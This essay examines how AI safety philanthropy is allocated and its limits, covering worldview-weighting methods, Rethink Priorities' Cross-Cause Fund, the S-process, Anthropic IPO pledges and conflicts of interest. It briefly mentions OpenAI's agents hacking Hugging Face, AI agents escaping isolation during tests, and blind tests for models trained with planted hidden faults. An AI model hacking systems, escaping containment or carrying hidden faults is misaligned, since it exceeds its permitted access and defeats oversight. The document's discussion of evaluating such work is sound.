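She could choose the option with the higher average, a rule philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. Or she could divide the money in proportion to her credence in each view and spend each share as that view recommends.

| Rule | Nets | AI safety | Good done, near-term view | Good done, long-term view | Average |
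|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $0 | $100 | 10 | 5,000 | 2,006 |
| Proportional shares | $60 | $40 | 64 | 2,060 | 862 |

She thinks the near-term view is more likely to be right, and if it is, following the highest average would do only a tenth of the good she could have done. Dividing the budget into proportional shares would give up 57% of the average value.

That 57% is meaningful only if a unit of good is the same size on both views. Suppose she instead scores each view out of 100, where 100 is the most good that $100 could do on that view. Nets now score 100 on the near-term view and 2 on the long-term view, while AI safety scores 10 and 100. The averages are 60.8 for nets and 46 for AI safety, so all the money should go to nets. Only the exchange rate between the two views has changed, not her credences or the facts, and nobody knows how to establish the right rate.

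The lack of a common unit is a serious problem when people disagree about values, but not when they disagree only about facts. If two forecasters both want to save as many lives as possible and differ only about the chance of an AI catastrophe, the donor can average their estimates, because both measure value in lives saved. Giving each forecaster a share of the money would waste some of it.

### Bargaining

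Proportional shares can also leave out options that rank highly on both views. Suppose the donor could fund screening of DNA orders, which helps prevent biological attacks with or without AI, and that each dollar does 0.8 units of good on the near-term view and 40 on the long-term view. She would buy no screening under proportional shares, because nets are slightly better on the near-term view and AI safety is slightly better on the long-term view.

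Suppose a delegate represents each view and the two can make a deal. Both should agree to put the whole $100 into screening, because that raises the good done from 64 to 80 on the near-term view and from 2,060 to 4,000 on the long-term view.

Nash bargaining picks the deal with the largest product of the delegates' gains. Here that means a split with gains of 16 and 1,940. Measuring one view's gains in different units multiplies every product by the same amount, so it can't change the choice. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining partly because it stops one extreme view from taking the whole budget.

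However, the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose nets and AI safety are again the only options. If each delegate would otherwise control a proportional share, they have no deal to make, and $60 goes to nets. If both would otherwise get nothing, the same formula gives $45 to nets and $55 to AI safety, whatever the donor's credences. Some versions of the formula take credences into account, but the donor still has to choose the fallback.

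### Limits on risk

Some donors object more to relying on very unlikely successes than to averaging across values. They can limit how much the best possible outcomes count. One of Rethink Priorities' rules gives simulated results full weight up to the 97.5th percentile. The weight then falls rapidly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero from the 99.9th.

A grant with a 5% chance of saving 200,000 people and a grant with a 1% chance of saving a million both save 10,000 people in expectation. Under this rule, the first grant counts as saving about 5,800 people and the second as saving about 30.

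This protects a donor from wild guesses about enormous benefits, but the results depend heavily on the cutoff, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes as a judgement call. It can also mislead a funder who makes many grants. If 100 independent grants each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, yet the rule makes each look almost worthless.

The rule greatly changes Rethink Priorities' scores for a donor who values future generations. The scores are roughly in years of human life.

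| Fund | Ordinary expected value | With the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The scores for catastrophic risk turn negative because grants might backfire, and the rule discounts the best outcomes but not the worst. The AI figures also imply that the fund's modelled benefits exceed its modelled harms by no more than about 4%, so a small error in either estimate could make the fund look harmful even to a risk-neutral donor.

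One view can also easily dominate an average of these scores. Suppose a donor gives 80% credence to discounting the best outcomes and 20% to ordinary expected value. Dividing a $10 million budget in proportion to credence would give $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Averaging the scores would give everything to Sentinel Bio, even if the donor's credence in ordinary expected value were only 5%.

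### The Cross-Cause Fund

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses these methods to divide donations among other funds. It started with eight: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. Rethink Priorities' researchers simulate what a dollar given to each fund might achieve, in units such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering, and estimate how quickly returns diminish.

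They then score each fund under a range of worldviews. Each worldview sets how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's, how much to count effects in each of six periods (from the next few years to more than 500 years away), and how to treat risk. Five of the 14 worldviews at launch, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to effects more than a century away.

The current model also separates the chance that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a person, and otherwise cannot suffer, has the same expected value as helping one that certainly suffers half as much as a person. Only the first is a gamble, so a donor who dislikes risk may treat them differently.

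Rethink Priorities uses six methods to combine the worldviews, down from nine at launch. Each method divides an imaginary budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and a fund's score falls as it receives money. The final split is an average of the six results, weighted by how much confidence Rethink Priorities has in each method.

According to readers who commented on the split, animal welfare received 46% of the money at launch, about 2.5 times as much as human welfare. That leaves roughly 36% for catastrophic risks, including AI. Rethink Priorities attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animals don't get all the money, because they count for little under some worldviews and the best animal charities can use only so much.

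AI had surprisingly little influence on this result. Rethink Priorities initially cut the value of all non-AI work by 40% to account for the chance that AI would disrupt or end that work. Its chief executive, Marcus Davis, chose the figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. But he reported that raising the cut to 90% would not give AI much more money. One reason is that AI work can score below zero under worldviews that reject long shots, in which case malaria nets still score higher after losing 90% of their value. Rethink Priorities has since replaced the single cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI makes the fund's work more valuable.

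The split doesn't depend on a guess about AI, so better evidence about AI would barely change it. That is reassuring for a donor who shares Rethink Priorities' views on risk, but it should worry one who doesn't.

The estimates for individual funds are also rough. In comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund: our first distribution round*, a researcher explained how the team estimated that The Humane League, an animal charity, helps 10 hens per dollar. The best available figures described the average effect of past spending, not the effect of the next dollar, so the team cut one of its two source estimates by 70%, a figure the researcher called a rough guess.

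The first distribution was just over $700,000, less than half of one $2 million step. Rethink Priorities still used the split for a $200 million budget, because it treats each gift as part of what one very large donor would give. That makes sense if other donors supply most of the $200 million. If they don't, the fund is allowing for diminishing returns that haven't happened yet.

### Results that users could not trace

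Rethink Priorities also offers the Donor Compass, an online quiz that runs the same model on a donor's own assumptions. In comments on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, one user complained that the quiz gave a final split without explaining how the answers led to it, which made the result hard to trust. A slider for the priority of AI risk also confused the user. Setting it to 0% seemed to mean that AI risk didn't matter, when it meant no extra adjustment, and the user couldn't tell what 20% or 50% meant. To the user, the advanced version looked like a raw spreadsheet with unexplained technical terms.

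Better labels would fix part of this problem, but the method itself also makes results hard to trace. A user's answer affects the scores under each worldview. Several methods then combine those scores, and the tool averages their results. The Donor Compass could help by showing how the budget split would change if the user altered one answer at a time.

Another reader worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that their preferences might influence hundreds of small judgements. Davis replied that the reader had misidentified the main contributors, and that no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased on the question. He asked critics to point to specific assumptions they thought were wrong. Critics can do this because the assumptions are published, but few donors have time to check them. A second team with different priorities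 could build its own model, and comparing the two models would show how much the results depend on who the researchers are.

### Taking turns

Funders can also let people with different views divide the money directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, does this through a method called the S-process. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the applicant where they value the next dollar most.

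Suppose Ana and Ben each have $40,000 to give and take turns giving $10,000, starting with Ana. Both think group X is the best use of money until it has $30,000. After that, Ana prefers group Y and Ben prefers group Z. Ben values each dollar at 8 if it goes toward X's first $30,000 and at 5 if it goes to Z. X reaches $30,000 after three turns, with $20,000 from Ana and $10,000 from Ben. Ana then gives her remaining $20,000 to Y, and Ben gives his remaining $30,000 to Z.

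Unlike averaging, this method gives Ben no reason to exaggerate. Multiplying all his values by ten changes nothing, because only the order of his own choices matters. It also lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund an unusual project that a committee would reject. But taking turns does not by itself let anyone block a grant they think is harmful.

Ben can still gain by hiding his enthusiasm for X. If he ranks it below Z, Ana will pay the whole $30,000 for X and have only $10,000 left for Y, while Ben gives all $40,000 to Z. X gets the same amount as before, and Ben has moved $10,000 from Ana's second choice to his own.

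Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) acknowledges that people can game the S-process to some extent, but argues that this would be obvious. Gaming would be obvious if Ben suddenly called X worthless, but he only has to lower his value for X from 8 to just under 5, which would look the same as an honest change of mind. The method therefore depends on evaluators who trust one another and expect to work together again.

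Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times. In its 2026 round, evaluators had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. They were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the work, or about nine minutes per application. He often spent much longer and still felt short of time.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, opens the S-process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Funders can choose which evaluators to follow, bring their own, or pick grants themselves. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, which saves time but means fewer people check each application. They receive 2% of the money they direct, so they have a reason to please funders as well as to judge well. Mowshowitz, who recommends the platform, signed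 up as one of its evaluators.

### Putting weights on AI safety achievements

Evaluators who agree that AI safety matters may still disagree about which achievements are worth paying for. In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked people who know AI and grantmaking well to assign weights to about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. He hopes to model parts of AI grantmaking, and perhaps one day automate them. If evaluators agreed on the weights, a funder could compare a new law with a technical result by multiplying the weight of each by the chance that a grant would achieve it.

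People might give different weights because their worldviews differ, or because they are choosing numbers almost at random. To tell these apart, Alexander also asked respondents to predict how he would fill in the survey himself. Since everyone is predicting the same answers, much of the variation in their predictions should be noise. If the variance were 100 for people's own weights and 64 for their predictions, about 36% of the variation in their own weights would reflect real disagreement.

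The test is imperfect because some respondents know Alexander's opinions less well than others and may give their own instead. It is still useful for deciding how to combine the answers. A funder can reduce noise by averaging more responses, but if respondents really disagree about values, averaging their answers raises the exchange-rate problem again.

### Whether fixed shares protect weak views

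Dividing money by worldview can lead a funder to keep supporting a weak view. If the funder gives a view 10% credence, $10 of every $100 is set aside for it, even when there are no good projects to fund under that view. Staff whose jobs depend on the money then have a reason to argue against lowering the credence.

The credences may also reflect past commitments more than careful thought. Rethink Priorities observes that effective altruism's three main causes were shaped heavily by which research was available and where the movement's early members lived. A funder that based its credences on its existing grants would be treating those accidents as evidence. Rethink Priorities also opposes giving each cause a fixed percentage, because the right split depends on how much money there is and which opportunities others have already funded.

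Defenders can reply that the shares belong to worldviews, not to causes or organisations. If someone finds a better way to help people alive today than buying nets, the near-term share should move to it. If a worldview offers nothing worth funding, funders can save its share or trade it for more weight for that worldview in a later decision. Abolishing shares would not necessarily limit the influence of views with low credence. In Rethink Priorities' example, averaging would allocate all the money according to a view with only 5% credence.

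This is a good answer to the claim that shares are worse than averaging, but inertia is still a danger. A funder could ask people outside its programmes to set the credences without seeing the current budget, and decide in advance what evidence would change them. It could also limit how much money it commits years ahead. Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations, which run to 2028, let health programmes plan and hire, but the money will be hard to redirect if new evidence in 2027 favours AI safety or animal welfare.

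## Obstacles to spending large sums well

Money set aside for AI safety does no good until somebody finds capable people to spend it. In 2016 the field had little money and few people. By the end of 2026 it has a lot of money and may get far more, but much of that wealth is in shares the owners can't yet sell, and few of the owners have said which causes they will support.

### Money spent, promised and predicted

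Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. About a third of the total went to AI safety. In September 2026, Berger told Smith that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year. This figure probably leaves out some commitments, because the $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes, over $1 billion for AI safety and over $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than $2 billion. On those figures, AI safety accounts for at most a little under half of the 2026 commitments.

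Funders may also not yet have paid out the money they have committed. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded little more than a third of the $1 billion it had committed to GiveWell's programmes.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Its priorities include "AI resilience", which overlaps with Coefficient Giving's work on AI risk, and using AI to prevent and treat disease, so only part of the money will go towards making AI safer.

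Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November created the largest new pool of money. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) uses Anthropic's prospectus to trace three separate promises to give shares away.

The first is the Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. But the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares have not passed to an independent charity, and Anthropic has not said when it will start giving the money away. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the money could go to non-profits, to efforts to help workers displaced by AI, or directly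 to groups of people.

Anthropic also matches the shares its employees give to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. About half the staff take part. The news site TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Most of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor later recommends grants. These accounts have no deadline for paying out the money.

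Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, together worth $112 billion at the listing price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued them at about $80 billion a month earlier, so their value rose by 40% although no money was given away. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, but may have to wait up to a year to sell the rest.

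The most widely quoted figure is a projection. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion, and spending 5% would come to $18.5 billion. Under Ransohoff's estimate, annual giving could also approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

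| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all causes, 2025 | Over $1 billion | Directed to grantees |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Commitments, some with conditions or later payments |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, 2026 | At least $1 billion | Plan |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares | Set aside, with no timetable |
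| Anthropic employees' gifts and the company's match | About $70 billion in shares | Pledged, mostly unsellable until spring |
| Anthropic founders' gifts | $112 billion in shares | Revocable pledges |
| All new giving from AI wealth | $37–40 billion a year | Projection |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because the projection already includes the Anthropic pledges and the OpenAI Foundation, and the amounts in shares are accumulated wealth rather than yearly spending.

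The money may well arrive more slowly than projected. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier ones. In Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, the philanthropy consultant Ben Morton Wright says he is "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed" to big problems.

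It's even less clear how much will go to AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch's interviews suggest AI safety groups and organisations linked to effective altruism are likely recipients. But the money promised so far is spread across many causes. Anthropic's gifts include $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with a food bank and a winter shelter, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits to help them use AI. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

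### Whether AI risk is still neglected

AI safety was a tiny field in 2015. If it spent $10 million a year then, another $10 million would have doubled its spending. Added to $1 billion, the same gift increases spending by 1% and, with logarithmic returns, would achieve about a seventieth as much. So AI safety is much less neglected than it was when Karnofsky made his case, even if money is now easier to use because researchers can test real systems.

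People who think AI safety is still neglected usually compare its funding with spending on AI itself. UNN reports that Anthropic needed about $70.7 billion to cover its computing and infrastructure commitments over the 12 months from the end of September. This one company's commitments are roughly 70 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in a year.

The ratio is striking, but it is weak evidence about how much good the next grant would do. A city can spend far more on building houses than on its fire brigade without the brigade being short of money. Some of Anthropic's computing power also goes to safety research. If the share were 5%, the starting point in Gan's model, it would cost about $3.5 billion, several times Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget. The comparison matters more if safety research has to keep up with capabilities, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's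 model of the race. In that case, a growing gap is bad however large the safety budget is.

The number of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money. If a tenth of the projected $37 billion a year went to AI safety, that $3.7 billion would pay for 23 grants the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which aims to employ 40 to 80 people. Twenty-three such institutes would need up to 1,840 people, and Resolution expects to struggle to hire enough experienced researchers for one.

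Even with a good estimate of total funding, we would not know how valuable the next grant would be. A field can have plenty of money for technical research and almost none for investigating accidents. Giving $2 million to a group that needs it to keep its only security expert may do far more good per dollar than funding the field as a whole.

The value of a grant also depends on what other funders would do without it. If a donor gives $1 million to a group that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have fully funded, the group ends up with no more money. Coefficient Giving then has $1 million more for its next-best grant, so the donor has in effect funded that grant instead. Donors can avoid this by asking larger funders which projects they considered good but turned down, and why.

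### Too few people to run and judge projects

Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was that recipients need mobile phones, so it raised money to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15. AI safety groups can't use the same approach to get more people who know how to run a research institute.

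A founder has to choose a problem that matters, recruit staff, and notice when the work is failing. Someone with these skills can usually earn a great deal at an AI company, and leaving may mean giving up shares. Government bodies face the same competition, and Berger says the AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have had trouble keeping staff. When Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, some may leave to start safety organisations, which could help as much as their donations.

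More money can move safety researchers between organizations without adding any to the field. Suppose a new institute spends $10 million a year on 20 researchers, or $500,000 each. If 15 of them would have done equally useful safety work elsewhere, the money has added only five researchers, at $2 million each. Higher salaries are worth paying if they persuade people to leave other kinds of work. But if every safety group raises pay to stop the others from hiring its staff, the field spends more for the same work.

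People who can judge the work are scarce too. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices were Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers, and they had only six days there. Funders need similar expertise to choose grants, and evaluators in the S-process had only about nine minutes for each application. If a funder hires the best of these people as grantmakers, they are no longer available to do the research.

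AI systems may relieve the shortage of researchers, so that a group could spend much of its budget on computing power instead of salaries. But people would still have to decide which questions to ask and whether the answers were right. METR's tests suggest that AI's judgement is improving more slowly than its other research skills. If so, automation would make experienced evaluators even scarcer.

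### Results that funders cannot see in time

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, and safe years are weak evidence that it worked.

Suppose a large programme either halves the yearly chance of catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, or does nothing. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% if the programme works and 90% if it doesn't. After ten safe years, a funder that started out thinking success was as likely as failure should raise its estimate only from 50% to 51%, so it would have learned almost nothing about whether the programme works despite funding it for a decade.

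Smaller accidents are more informative because they happen more often. A funder that paid for better ways to isolate AI agents could check whether fewer escaped during tests. It would need to count escapes per test, since companies run more tests every year, and account for improvements in reporting. Even if the rate clearly fell, the same methods might not hold against a much more capable system.

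Funders therefore rely on proxies, such as how many papers a group publishes, how many people it trains or how many companies adopt its recommendations. Grantees can do well on all of these without reducing the risk. An evaluation group that needs companies to use its tests has a reason to write tests that companies will pass. A policy group can claim success when a developer publishes a safety plan, even if the plan requires nothing new of the developer. Even if all these groups are honest, funders will tend to give more to whichever ones score well, and over time those groups will come to make up most of the field. If funders came to rely on weights like those in Scott Alexander's survey, grantees would also learn which achievements earned the most funding.

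Some proxies can be much better than others. Suppose a training programme costs $3 million, and 70 of its 100 graduates work in AI safety a year later. That looks like about $43,000 per recruit. But if the programme chose at random among equally good applicants, and 50 of every 100 it rejected also found jobs in the field, it added only 20 people, at $150,000 each. That might still be a good use of money.

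A funder could check technical work by paying one team to train a model with a hidden fault and another to find the fault without being told what to look for. The second team should also examine models with no planted fault, because a method that flags every model is useless. This test is harder to game than a count of papers, but it shows only that a method can find the kinds of faults people know how to plant.

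### Work that large donors cannot fund

US tax law bars charities from supporting political candidates and limits their lobbying, with tighter lobbying limits for private foundations. Anthropic has said it will not use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But many remedies for AI risk require legislation, so somebody has to pay for political work. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes rightly counts this as policy spending, not charity.

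In politics, money from AI companies is a poor substitute for independent money, because legislators may suspect that a company wants rules its rivals will find harder to meet. Individuals who work for neither the companies nor the big foundations are better placed to give. A legal political donation from one of them may do much more good than an equal gift to a research group that several large funders already support.

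Large funders may also hesitate over projects that are legal but awkward. A foundation that needs an AI company's cooperation might not want to pay a whistleblower's legal costs there. It also can't credibly hire its harshest critics, since readers would wonder what the critics had left out. These projects are often cheap, and a few independent donors could support many of them.

### Watchdogs and the companies they judge

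TNW argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies that develop it. Redwood Research, for example, received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has so far come from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but the next wave of funding will come largely from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW warns that if those shares crashed, the money for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing became stronger.

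Relying on donations backed by Anthropic shares gives safety groups a reason to avoid damaging the company's share price while it is doing well. This is more worrying than a crash, which groups can protect themselves against by saving. On 23 November, the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth about $144 billion. A damning report that took 10% off Anthropic's share price would have cut that by $14 billion, roughly 14 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even without pressure from donors, a safety group might soften its wording or study a different company.

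The bias could also be against OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Spear's notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving. A group funded by Coefficient Giving might therefore seem to have a reason to be hard on OpenAI. The public accounts contain no evidence that this affected the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI's supporters could use the connection to dismiss the investigation's findings.

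Berger replies that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and does not share the personal stakes in the rivalry between the two companies. He also argues that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. In his view, governments move too slowly, companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and regulators may later hire the experts whom donors have supported.

This argument is strong for philanthropy in general but much weaker as a defence of relying on donors who own shares in AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz gave up any personal gain when they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, but a non-profit that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

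Older foundations could provide some of the money instead. Ten of them, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, have promised $500 million over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That is $100 million a year, about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments. Most of the group's priorities, such as labour, education and the humanities, are closer to present harms than to catastrophe. Some members also have conflicts of interest. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, another member of the group, explained why they had bought shares in Anthropic.

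*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. This is some evidence that the prospect of donations has not silenced the company's critics. It may also mean that donors loyal to Anthropic will favour groups that stayed on good terms with it. Better evidence will come when those donors start choosing grantees.

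Several safeguards would help:

- Donors could sell their shares in AI companies before funding anyone who evaluates those companies.
- They could give several years' money in advance, so that they can't withdraw it after an unwelcome report.
- An evaluation group could limit how much of its budget comes from people with shares in any one company. A group that gets 15% of its income from Anthropic's shareholders can survive their anger, while one that gets 60% probably can't.
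- Evaluators could publish their own shareholdings and insist on the right to publish their findings.

A pooled fund would help more if its donors had no say in which group examined which company. The best option would be a compulsory fee on AI companies, which a public body would collect and pay to evaluators. This would require a law, and the public body would have to resist lobbying by the same companies. Cameron Meyer Shorb, head of the non-profit Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The same lesson should apply to a group of funders who all hold the same two stocks.

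### Project Tailwind

Funders have begun to look for founders instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects, saying there are critical, unsolved problems "that no one owns".

Researchers tend to propose work that suits their existing skills, so a problem that falls between fields can go unaddressed for years even when funders would gladly pay for work on it. A public call for such work addresses this gap and may also reach experienced managers and engineers who have never thought of themselves as safety researchers. But it gives one funder even more influence over what the field works on. New groups will also compete with existing ones for staff, and a person willing to start an organisation may not be able to run it.

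The number of applications or new organisations would be poor evidence of Project Tailwind's success. Suppose it led to 20 organisations with ten staff each. If 120 of those 200 people had left other safety groups, the project would have added 80 people to the field, and some of the groups they left might be worse off. Coefficient Giving could measure the project's effect by asking all applicants, when they apply, what they would do if rejected, and then following those it narrowly rejected. If most of them started similar projects with funding from elsewhere, the call for applications would have changed little.

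After two or three years, outsiders could judge the work itself. A group that set out to detect hidden faults should find them in blind tests. One that set out to help governments should be able to name the officials who used its work and the decisions that changed as a result. Support from donors with no ties to Coefficient Giving would also be encouraging, if they had examined the work themselves rather than simply followed a larger funder. Coefficient Giving should also be willing to close some projects. If all 20 were still running after three years, it would be more likely that Coefficient Giving had stopped checking them than that all had succeeded.
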